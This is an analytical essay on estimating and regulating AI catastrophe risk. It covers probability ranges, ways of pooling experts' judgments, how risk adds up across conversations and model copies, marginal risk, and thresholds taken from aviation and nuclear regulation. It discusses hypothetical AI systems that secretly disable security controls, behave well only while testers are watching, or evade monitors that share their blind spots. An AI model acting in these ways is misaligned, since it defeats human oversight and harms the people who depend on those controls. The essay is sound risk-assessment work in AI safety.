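An assessor who can't defend a single number can give a range and check which decisions are the same throughout it. Say the range is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, and a safeguard would halve the risk. The safeguard then saves between $50,000 and $5 million in expected losses. If it costs $30,000, the company should buy it without further argument about the probability. If it costs $1 million, it is worth buying only if the risk is above 1 in 5,000, so the company needs better evidence on that particular point. (The ends of the range are still judgments, and a range wide enough to be safe may settle nothing.)

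Lohn (2026), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes measures that aren't probabilities, such as Belief and Plausibility, in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1 in 6, the share of sides known to have one. The evidence against a star covers 2 in 6, and the other 3 in 6 is ignorance. The Plausibility of a star is 4 in 6, the share of sides that could have one. Someone asked for a probability might look only at the three known sides and say 1 in 3.

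An expert can report the same three quantities about a catastrophe: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Lohn converts them to a probability with C / (C + N). Here are two reports that both give 1 in 10,000:

| | C | N | I | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Second assessor | 0.00001 | 0.09999 | 0.9 | 90.001% |

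The first assessor has strong evidence that the assistant is safe. The second has examined very little, and what they have seen is reassuring. The table can help a company decide whether to release the model now or investigate first. If the company required both a low Belief and a low Plausibility before release, it would run more tests after reading the second assessor's report. Ordinary probability can also express much of this difference, through Lewis's notion of resilience, but a single figure of 1 in 10,000 does not show it.

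The method becomes riskier when a company combines experts' answers. In Lohn's example, two experts assign 15% and 20% of their belief to catastrophe and the rest to safety. Multiplying their answers gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on safety, and 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the company had set a limit of 10% on Plausibility, the model would pass under Dempster's rule and fail under Yager's.

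Dempster's rule also treats each expert's assessment as independent evidence. It would combine two reports of 1 in 10,000, each with no ignorance, into about 1 in 100 million, which is absurd if both experts had read the same test reports. For experts who share evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging that would leave the figure at 1 in 10,000. He concedes that the combination rules can produce paradoxes, and that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them.

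## Adding up risk across conversations, copies and models

Pooling experts' answers gives a company one probability for one event. But an assistant with a million conversations a day has a million opportunities to misbehave, so the company also has to work out how a small risk per conversation adds up across all of them. It faces the same problem with copies of the assistant, later releases and other companies' models.

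### The chance of at least one failure

Call it a failure when the assistant secretly disables a security control. As in the zero-failure test, N independent conversations that each fail with probability p all stay clean with probability (1 − p)^N. Otherwise at least one fails, so

P(at least one failure in N conversations) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Conversations | Time at a million a day | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
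|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 minutes | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 14 minutes | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 2.4 hours | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 day | 100 | Nearly 100% |

As long as N × p is well below 1, the chance of a failure is close to N × p. Beyond that, the chance levels off toward 100%, while the expected number of failures keeps growing. The daily number of failures will usually be between 80 and 120, with only about a 1 in a million chance of exceeding 150.

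These calculations assume that the conversations are independent and that the company knows p. Without those assumptions, the other results can change even if the average stays at 1 in 10,000.

### Three cases with the same average

Suppose an assessor's credence that any given conversation will fail is 1 in 10,000. At least three different beliefs could lie behind that number:

- Independent failures: the assessor is sure that conversations fail independently, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000.
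- Partial flaw: the assessor has a 1% credence that the assistant has a flaw that makes it fail in 1 conversation in 100. Without the flaw it never fails.
- Total flaw: the assessor has a credence of 1 in 10,000 that a flaw makes the assistant fail in every conversation. Without the flaw it never fails.

Here is what each belief implies for a million conversations:

| | Expected failures | Chance of any failure | Worst outcome to plan for | Expected failures still to come if the first 10,000 conversations are clean |
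|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 100 | Nearly 100% | About 150 failures | 99 |
| Partial flaw | 100 | 1% | About 10,000 failures | Practically 0 |
| Total flaw | 100 | 0.01% | 1 million failures | 0 |

Which of these is worst depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. If each failure costs $1,000 to repair, the expected cost is $100,000 in every row. If a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, independent failures are by far the worst, because the catastrophe will almost certainly happen on the first day. Suppose instead that engineers can easily restore a few hundred security controls a day, and attackers can do serious damage only if 5,000 are off at once. Independent failures are then nearly harmless, while the partial flaw carries a 1% risk of serious damage.

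The last column shows what the assessor learns from a clean start. As in Lewis's coin example, someone who is certain of the rate learns nothing. A single clean conversation rules out the total flaw. An assistant with the partial flaw would get through 10,000 conversations without misbehaving with probability 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44, so by Bayes' rule the credence in that flaw falls almost to zero. Even 1,000 clean conversations would lower it from 1% to less than 1 in 2 million.

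After a first failure, the next conversation still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing if failures are independent. With the partial flaw, the chance jumps to 1 in 100, and with the total flaw, to 100%. A company that believes failures are independent can reasonably repair the damage and carry on, but one that suspects a flaw should probably suspend the service.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* gives three reasons a model might carry out sabotage, which roughly match these cases. The model might make innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, pursue dangerous goals occasionally, or pursue them persistently. The match is imperfect because a model with persistent goals might behave well until it saw a good opportunity.

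### De Finetti's theorem

In each of the three cases, the assessor assigns probabilities to possible failure rates and treats the conversations as independent given the rate. Bruno de Finetti proved that a much wider range of beliefs can be expressed this way, including those of people who never think about rates.

His theorem applies to exchangeable beliefs, meaning that your credence in a sequence of outcomes depends on how many failures it contains and not on their order. If one of three conversations fails, you consider it equally likely to be the first, second or third. Exchangeable trials needn't be independent. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, an online essay on the theorem, points out that if draws from a bag of marbles were independent, you would learn nothing about the next marble from drawing a hundred red ones in a row.

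Poirier (2010) uses the Pólya urn as an example in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. After each random draw, the ball goes back in along with another of the same color. Each draw changes the odds for the next, so the draws are dependent. But the order of the colors doesn't affect a sequence's probability. Red-black-black has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12, and so do black-red-black and black-black-red.

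Nobody set a fixed rate of red for this urn. Yet its sequences have exactly the probabilities they would have if somebody had picked a rate between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and then drawn independently at that rate. De Finetti showed that something similar is true of all exchangeable beliefs about an unlimited series of yes-or-no trials. If the beliefs are also coherent, they match those of someone who thinks there is an unknown rate r and has a credence for each value it might take. For a particular sequence of n trials with s failures,

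P(sequence) = Σ (credence that the rate is r) × r^s × (1 − r)^(n − s)

where the sum runs over the possible rates (and becomes an integral if they form a continuous range). The partial flaw has only two terms, a 99% credence in a rate of 0 and a 1% credence in a rate of 1 in 100.

Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, sketches why the theorem holds. Suppose the first n conversations are part of a much longer series of N. If you knew how many of the N would fail, exchangeability would make every arrangement of those failures equally likely. The first n conversations would then be like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls. When N is far larger than n, replacing the balls would barely change the probabilities, so the draws are almost independent, each with a probability of failure equal to the share of failures in the whole series. You don't know that share, but you have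 credences about it, and these become your credences about r as N grows without limit.

The series has to be long for this to work. Suppose an auditor knows that exactly one of two conversations contains a planted failure but has no idea which. The auditor's beliefs are exchangeable, but no unknown rate can reproduce them, because independent trials at any rate between 0 and 1 would sometimes give two failures or none. For longer series, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) that the error from assuming an unknown rate is at most 4k/n for the first k of n yes-or-no trials. For the first 10,000 of the assistant's 730 million conversations, the error is at most about 1 in 18,000.

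### How the theorem connects belief and frequency

The theorem connects the subjective and frequency readings of probability. Poirier explains that the credences about r can be understood as beliefs about the long-run frequency of failures. De Finetti, in a 1974 preface reproduced in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, called the result a bridge between his approach and the older one. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, thinks subjectivism could gain credibility among statisticians only once exchangeability had tied belief to frequency.

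A count of failures can therefore settle some disagreements among the company's assessors. If two assessors both regard the conversations as exchangeable, they agree on how probable any record is at each possible failure rate, and differ only in how probable they thought each rate was at the start. Their estimates will converge as the record grows, unless one of them ruled out the true rate from the start.

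The theorem also shows that, to add up risk, a reader needs the assessor's whole spread of credence about the rate, or at least a few points on it. A report of "1 in 10,000 per conversation" gives only the average, which is the same in all three cases above. Someone who started with the Pólya urn's even spread of credence and then saw 10,000 clean conversations would also put the chance that the next one fails at about 1 in 10,000. But they would put the chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 conversations at 50%, while someone certain that the rate is 1 in 10,000 would put it at 63%.

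De Finetti drew a stronger conclusion, that "probability does not exist" outside people's beliefs. On his view, talk of an unknown chance is just a convenient way to describe symmetrical credences. Schwarz develops a version of this idea but says it has not been widely accepted. One worry is that two scientists whose beliefs have very different symmetries could assign the same radioactive element half-lives of 42 seconds and 42 years, and we want to say that one of them is wrong. Schwarz has also questioned whether rational credences should have the symmetry that the theorem requires. Assessors can use the mathematics without taking a side. For a fixed prompt, they also have the model's computed probabilities, which don't depend on anyone's beliefs.

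### When the order of conversations matters

Poirier cites the view that judging trials exchangeable means admitting you can't tell them apart. An assessor can often tell conversations apart, and in those cases the theorem doesn't apply.

Users change, so the conversations of a few enthusiasts in the first week aren't exchangeable with those of schoolchildren and criminals six months later. The company may also update the model, so that conversations before and after the update come from different weights. In both cases, the assessor can sort the conversations into groups, such as one for each version and type of user, and treat only those within a group as exchangeable, but each group then has a shorter record.

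Agents that affect one another cause a different problem. Suppose the assistant sometimes leaves notes in shared files, and a note about a disabled control can lead the next copy to disable another. Suppose also that the chance of failure is 1 in 20,000 after a clean conversation and 1 in 2 after a failure. The long-run rate is still 1 in 10,000, but failures come in runs that average two failures each. The chance of at least one failure in 10,000 conversations falls from 63% to 39%, and each incident tends to be larger. Poirier describes a weaker condition, partial exchangeability, that can handle series in which each outcome depends on the one before.

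Misbehavior timed to an opportunity is the most serious exception. Suppose the assessor has a credence of 1 in 10,000 that the assistant will behave well in its first 10,000 conversations, while testers are watching closely, and fail in every one after that. The expected number of failures in a million conversations is 99, almost the same as for the total flaw. But 10,000 clean conversations leave the assessor's credence unchanged, because the assistant would produce them whether or not it had the flaw. An assessor who treats tests and later use as exchangeable assumes that this kind of flaw can't occur.

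### Copies of one model

Every copy of the assistant runs on the same weights. A million conversations therefore differ in their requests and random draws but share the result of the same training. If training left a flaw, every copy has it. The flaw is a common cause, meaning a single fact that makes many failures occur together.

Common causes matter most when a company uses one copy to check another. Suppose the assistant tries to disable a control in 1 conversation in 10,000, and a second copy reviews every action and misses 1 bad action in 100. If the two errors were independent, a bad action would get through in 1 conversation in a million. Now suppose half of the attempts come from a mistaken belief that the control is obsolete. The reviewer shares that belief and approves all of them. The combined rate is

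0.00005 × 1 + 0.00005 × 0.01 = 0.0000505

or about 1 in 20,000, fifty times higher than the independent calculation. Making the reviewer better at catching the other attempts would barely help. Reliability engineers often call the share of failures with a common cause the beta factor, and here it is a half. A reviewer from a different developer might lower it, though models trained on similar data may share some of the same mistakes.

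The at-least-one formula can also support an argument for safety. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a blog post about Anthropic's August report, the company argues that a model causing harm would probably make many attempts, many of them visible to monitors, and that the monitors would probably catch at least one. The argument covers only harms that the company could still reverse. If monitors have an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, they will catch at least one of 50 attempts with probability 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. But the monitors might, like the near-identical test suites described earlier, always catch one method in ten and never catch the others. If the model used the same method every time, the probability of catching it would then stay at 10%. The argument therefore depends on evidence that a monitor that misses one attempt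 still has a fair chance of catching the next.

Copies of one model can also expose separate organizations to the same risk. Anthropic expected the general public, major governments and large technology companies, including some of its rivals, to use Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose five of these governments and companies each calculate a 1 in 10,000 risk of sabotage by the model. If the risk comes entirely from one shared flaw that would lead to sabotage at all five, the chance that any of them suffers sabotage is still 1 in 10,000, but they would all suffer it together and couldn't count on each other for help.

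### Successive releases

A company that replaces its model several times a year also has to add up risk over releases. It can do this without knowing how they are related. For any two events,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The chance that at least one of two events happens is the sum of their chances minus the chance that both happen, which the sum counts twice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a die has a 1/2 chance of landing on an odd number and a 1/2 chance of landing below 4. Both happen if it lands on 1 or 3, so the chance of at least one is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6 = 4/6. The chance subtracted is never negative, so the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. Mathematicians call this the union bound.

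If each of 20 releases has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is at most the sum, 20 in 10,000 or 0.2%. It is exactly 0.2% if no two releases could both cause one, 0.1998% if the releases are independent, and 0.01% if one shared flaw decides the outcome for all of them. The sum is a useful upper limit here because it is small. For a million conversations at 1 in 10,000 each, the sum is 100, which isn't a useful limit because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

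The union bound removes the need to assume independence, but it can't correct a wrong input. A company usually assesses all its releases with the same methods, and a mistake in the methods would affect every figure. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a faulty safety argument, there is a 1% chance that the methods are unsound, and each release would then carry a 5% risk. If that risk is independent from one release to the next, the chance of a catastrophe over 20 releases is

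0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × (1 − 0.95^20) = 0.84%

which is four times the supposed maximum. The 0.2% limit holds only if each 1 in 10,000 already allows for errors in the assessment.

### Marginal risk and industry-wide risk

When there are several developers, the assessor has to decide whose risk to count. Marginal risk is the risk one model or company adds to some baseline, and absolute risk is the total. In its February report, Anthropic promises to give both for each threat. It defines marginal risk as the risk its systems pose "over and above" that of other developers' systems. Its industry-wide figure is the total risk if all developers had models and practices like its own.

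Marginal risks don't generally add up to the total. Suppose there are two developers, and the risk of a catastrophe with both models available is 2%:

| How the models cause the catastrophe | Risk with only one model | Marginal risk of each | Sum of the marginal risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model has its own separate route | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| An attacker needs either model | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| An attacker needs both models | 0% | 2% | 4% |

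In the second row, each developer can truthfully report that its model adds no risk, since without it the attacker would use the other one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares this to a worker who has jobs at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the other four would have made the worker ill anyway, but some courts would hold every mine liable.

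The brief found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred in some way to their competitors' risk. Meta's framework, for instance, treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. If two companies followed this rule in the case shown in the second row, neither model would count as critical.

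When several developers each pose a large risk of catastrophe, removing one may barely lower the total, even if the risks are independent, because another developer would probably cause a catastrophe anyway. The online post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reader replied with an example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is then 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%. Without one of them it would still be 96%, so each adds 3.2 percentage points, a thirty-first of the total. The post's estimate is about right when the risks are small and independent. Ten developers at 1 in 10,000 each would produce a total of almost exactly 10 in 10,000, so each would add about a tenth of the total.

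Developers have a reasonable argument for using marginal risk. If attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, an expensive safeguard on one model may protect nobody. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe. The company's earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The new policy drops that commitment because of what it calls a collective action problem.

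Williams, Dreksler and colleagues reply that the argument holds only under conditions that are hard to check. Attackers must know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. The argument also applies differently to accidents, which increase with the number of people who use an unsafe model. It is weakest for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second model with the same chance raises the total to about 2%, whatever the first developer has done. Claim (c), about a hidden disposition, concerns loss of control, so the existence of dangerous rivals is no reason to discount it.

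### Baselines that move

A developer can also make its marginal risk look smaller by choosing a later baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently say which one they use.

Limiting the relative rather than the absolute increase in risk makes a large difference over time. Suppose the industry-wide risk is 1 in 10,000 per year, and every developer follows a rule that a new model may raise the existing risk by at most 10%. After 20 releases that each use the full allowance, the annual risk is 6.7 in 10,000. After 50, it is 117 in 10,000 (1.2%), even though no developer has broken the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns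 of this kind of exponential growth. A limit on the absolute increase would make the growth linear. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

It also warns against including the risk a developer expects from its competitors' future models. Each company could then behave recklessly because it expected the others to, and all of their forecasts would come true.

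A fixed baseline solves the problem for risks that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, mostly from historical rates, and then estimates how much the models add. It notes that loss of control has no such baseline. Before AI models existed, the risk of losing control of one was zero, so the marginal risk measured from that point equals the total risk.

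*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists as unsolved the problem of measuring how risk accumulates across the industry. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. It has also promised to explain how comparisons with competitors affected its decisions when those comparisons are part of its reason for going ahead in a high-risk industry. These disclosures would help, but Anthropic's industry-wide estimate assumes that every other developer is as careful as Anthropic. If some are less careful, the total risk is higher than the estimate, and Anthropic can't calculate it without information that its competitors may not share.

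## Writing a probability into a safety threshold

A regulator could require every developer to hand over that information and then set one limit for all. A risk threshold is a limit on estimated risk above which a company may not develop, release or use a system. People who propose one for AI often cite numbers from older industries: one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic aircraft system failures, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year for deaths from accidents at British nuclear sites, and 1 in 10,000 per year for core damage at an American reactor. In the regulators' own documents, these numbers are guidelines rather than hard limits, and nobody shows compliance by counting accidents.

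### One in a billion per flight-hour

US regulations require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), counts a type of failure as extremely improbable if its average probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less. Manufacturers may also show compliance in other ways.

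British regulators derived the number from their work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems. All catastrophic system failures together should therefore happen less than once in 10 million hours. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 types of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share:

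(1 in 1,000,000) × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The limit therefore applies to each type of failure separately. An aircraft with 300 possible types of failure, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended total risk. Capping the risk from each route to an AI catastrophe would have the same weakness, and developers know much less about the possible routes than aircraft makers know about how their systems fail.

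To estimate such a small probability, engineers collect failure rates for individual parts and combine them in a fault tree, a diagram that works down from the catastrophe to the combinations of part failures that would cause it. Suppose an aircraft loses its controls only if two separate channels both fail, and each has a 2 in 100,000 chance of failing in a one-hour flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.4 in a billion, which meets the guideline. But if 1% of each channel's failures have a common cause that disables both, the chance is about 200 in a billion. The FAA warns that failures may not be independent in practice and expects a separate analysis of whether they are. It also accepts that data on parts are imprecise, so an estimate of three in a billion can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion.

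The FAA intends the figure only for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, such as parts that fail at a known rate. It considers pilots' errors infeasible to quantify. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts "development assurance", meaning disciplined methods for specifying, building and checking the system, which are stricter when a failure would do more harm. This partly answers Littlewood's question about how Airbus could claim one in a billion for aircraft controlled by software. The calculation covers failing parts, while confidence in the software comes largely from how engineers developed it. An AI model's misbehavior is more like a design error than a worn-out part, so it falls in the category where aviation relies least on the number.

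Meeting the number isn't sufficient either. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion won't satisfy the FAA. With narrow exceptions, the FAA also won't accept a design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, however reliable the part is.

### Nuclear guidelines in Britain and the United States

In its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two levels for the risk that an accident at a nuclear site kills a particular person outside it. The upper level is 1 in 10,000 per year and the lower level is 1 in a million. Risks above the upper level are unacceptable. Between the two, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, which is what the law requires. An operator with a risk of 1 in 100,000 can therefore still break the law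 by refusing a cheap improvement.

The unit of exposure is easy to get wrong. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler and two colleagues, gives the British figures as risks per "plant-year", but ONR adds up the risk from every facility on a site. A single facility that just met ONR's separate limits on accident frequencies would pose a risk of at most about 1 in 100,000 per year to someone off the site, a tenth of the upper level.

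ONR's draft revision of these principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps both numbers but applies them to people on the site as well. It also states that the framework "has no legal status" and exists to direct inspectors' attention. Inspectors should not seek further improvements when the risk is credibly estimated to be below 1 in a million. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) proposes calling the figures "risk indicators" instead of "numerical targets", partly to make clear that the lower levels are not goals for operators. ONR planned to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

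ONR has another pair of levels for accidents that kill 100 or more people. It treats a risk above 1 in 100,000 per year as unacceptable, and it stops asking for improvements below 1 in 10 million per year. The objective that Buhl and colleagues sketched for AI also used 1 in 10 million per year, but as the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, and for larger events, those with at least 1,000 deaths. Anyone who borrows a nuclear number for AI also has to decide whether it marks the point where a risk becomes unacceptable or the point where no more improvements are required.

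The American figure concerns damage to the reactor core, which may or may not harm anyone outside. It is in the NRC's *RG 1.174*, guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for operators who want to change the terms on which it licensed a plant. What matters most is how much the change would increase the frequency of core damage:

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
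|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

The NRC calls the lines between these regions "intentionally blurry" and reviews a request more closely the nearer it is to a line. A hundred reactors, each with a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, would have one core-damage accident per century on average, so no single plant's record could show whether it meets the guideline. Operators instead estimate the frequency with a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the frequencies of events such as earthquakes and pipe breaks with the chances that safety equipment and staff fail to respond.

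Many of the inputs are uncertain, and the NRC explains that analysts' probability distributions for them can be read as degrees of belief. The NRC then compares the mean of the resulting distribution with the guideline. Calculating that mean correctly takes some care. Suppose that core damage requires two pumps of the same model to fail. The analyst has a 90% credence that such pumps fail 1 time in 1,000 and a 10% credence that they fail 1 time in 50. The mean failure rate is 2.9 in 1,000, and squaring it gives 8.4 in a million for both pumps. But if the higher rate is right, it is right for both pumps:

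0.9 × (1/1,000)² + 0.1 × (1/50)² = 0.000041

or 41 in a million, almost five times as much. The pumps fail independently once we know their rate, but our ignorance of the rate affects both. Two copies of an AI model that check each other's work present the same problem.

The numbers in these industries mix all three readings of probability. Failure rates for pumps and valves begin as frequencies. Engineers who apply these rates to a new plant treat them as tendencies of the equipment under that plant's conditions, which is close to the propensity reading. Where data are thin, they use expert judgment, and the spread around each value is a degree of belief. The result is a credence about an accident the plant has never had.

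The NRC also acknowledges that the calculation omits some influences, such as how well an organization performs, because nobody has a method for including them. It therefore doesn't decide a case on calculated risk alone. Operators must also show that the plant keeps several layers of defense and adequate safety margins.

### Probability of frequency

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gave risk analysts a way to distinguish these readings. It defined risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. It used "frequency" for how often something would happen over many repetitions, even imaginary ones, and "probability" for a degree of belief. An analyst who doesn't know the frequency can assign a probability to each value it might have. This "probability of frequency" has the same mathematical form as the beliefs about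 an unknown rate in de Finetti's theorem. *Formalisms for Handling Phenomenological Uncertainties* (Kaplan, 1993) returned to these concepts after other researchers had studied whether the liner of a certain type of reactor containment would fail after a core melt.

With this vocabulary, a regulator can ask for different things that all sound like "at most 1 in 10,000". Suppose assessors examine two AI assistants and report these beliefs about how often each one misbehaves:

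| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Credences about the rate | 99% for 1 in 100,000; 1% for 1 in 50 | 80% for 1 in a million; 20% for 1 in 5,000 |
| Credence that the next conversation goes wrong | 2.1 in 10,000 | 0.4 in 10,000 |
| Credence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 80% |
| Chance of 30,000 clean test conversations | 73% | 78% |

If the law requires the credence that the next conversation goes wrong to be at most 1 in 10,000, only B is legal. If it requires 95% credence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, only A is legal. If it requires a test of 30,000 conversations with no failures, either may pass.

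The second requirement doesn't depend on how bad the remaining possibilities are, so A's 1% chance of a terrible rate doesn't count against A, whereas the first requirement counts that chance in full. "At most 1 in 10,000" could mean either requirement, so a law that contained only those words would let companies choose between them.

### Three forms of rule

In legal language, the rules might look like this:

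- **Rate cap:** In a test on conversations drawn at random from ordinary use, the 95% upper confidence bound on the misbehavior rate must be below 1 in 10,000.
- **Credence cap:** The assessor's credence that the model will cause a catastrophe during its deployment must be at most 1 in 10,000.
- **Mixed rule:** The assessor must be at least 95% sure that the misbehavior rate in deployment is below 1 in 10,000.

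| | Can outsiders verify compliance? | Main way to game it | Does it cover hidden dispositions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cap | Yes, with access to conversations and grading | Choose easy conversations or a lenient grader; retest until a version passes | No, unless the test triggers them |
| Credence cap | They can check the reasoning but not the number | Hire an optimistic assessor | Yes, if the assessor considers them |
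| Mixed rule | They can check the test data but not the starting beliefs | Assume that bad rates are unlikely | Only those that would cause frequent misbehavior |

The rate cap is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can repeat the test and get roughly the same answer. But a company can take the test many times. A model whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test that allows no failures. If the company submits 14 slightly different versions of such a model, there is a 51% chance that at least one passes. The regulator would have to count every attempt, draw the sample itself and check the grader for missed cases.

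A credence cap can take account of everything an assessor knows, including reasons to think the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it, but the result depends on who the assessor is. Suppose five qualified assessors would report credences of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000. A company that can choose its assessor will hire one of the last two and pass. If the regulator instead uses the median, 1 in 5,000, or the mean, about 1 in 440, the company fails. The regulator should therefore appoint the assessors and decide in advance how to combine their answers. Even then, the assessors may feel pressure to report credences below the limit. Koessler and colleagues list this incentive to produce artificially low estimates among the main arguments against risk thresholds.

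The mixed rule makes the assessor separate what testing has shown from what is still a matter of judgment. A regulator could reduce the problem with Assistant A by setting several limits, such as 95% credence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 and 99.9% credence that it is below 1 in 1,000. Assistant A would then fail. ONR similarly sets lower frequency limits for more severe accidents. Its upper level for a facility allows accidents that give a very small radiation dose to someone off-site about once a year, but allows accidents that give the largest doses only once in 10,000 years.

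Severity matters just as much for AI. An assistant certain to cause exactly one catastrophe in its 730 million conversations has a rate far below 1 in 10,000, so it could satisfy both the rate cap and the mixed rule. A limit suited to ordinary misbehavior is useless for catastrophes, and the obvious remedy is a much lower limit.

### A billion conversations a year

Suppose the regulator wants the chance of any catastrophe in a year to be at most 1 in 10,000, and the assistant has a billion conversations a year. If conversations are independent, the highest permissible chance per conversation is

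p = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(1/1,000,000,000)

or about 1 in 10 trillion. By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 trillion clean conversations, which is 30,000 years of service.

Aviation avoids such tests by multiplying. The company could try the same approach by putting two barriers between the assistant's misbehavior and a catastrophe. Say the assistant attempts something dangerous in 1 conversation in 100,000, a monitor misses 1 attempt in 10,000, and a separate system fails to contain 1 missed attempt in 10,000. The product is 1 in 10 trillion. To test each factor separately, the company would need about 300,000 clean conversations, 30,000 staged attempts that the monitor catches and 30,000 more that the containment system stops. That is feasible. (Three separate 95% bounds guarantee only 85% confidence that all three hold.)

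The calculation fails if the barriers share a weakness. Suppose 1 attempt in 1,000 uses a trick that defeats both. The chance of catastrophe is then about 1 in 100 million per conversation, or ten catastrophes a year instead of one every 10,000 years. To rule out every such trick by testing the two barriers together, the company would have to stage about 300 million attempts that resemble those a capable model would really make.

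The conversion also assumes that conversations are independent. If the danger is instead a flaw that every conversation shares, the regulator needs to cap the credence that the model has that flaw, and such a cap is hard to enforce.

Aviation's ban on single points of failure may be easier to adapt than its numerical threshold. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. The equivalent for the assistant would be a rule that no action by one model can disable a critical security control without approval from something that doesn't share its weights. An inspector can check much of this by examining the system's permissions, without estimating any probability. The rule wouldn't establish that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, but it would limit the harm from a hidden disposition even if every assessor had underestimated the chance that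 it exists.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Most AI developers that have set thresholds define them by what a model can do, not by how much risk it poses. A capability threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. When a model reaches it, the company has to add safeguards before going further. Governments also use compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

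Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because risk is what society cares about. With a fixed limit, a company can't decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the results for a model it wants to release. It can also choose the cheapest safeguards that keep risk within the limit. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and setting the limit requires a judgment about how much harm to accept in return for the benefits. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. If risk estimates improve, companies can use the risk threshold more directly.

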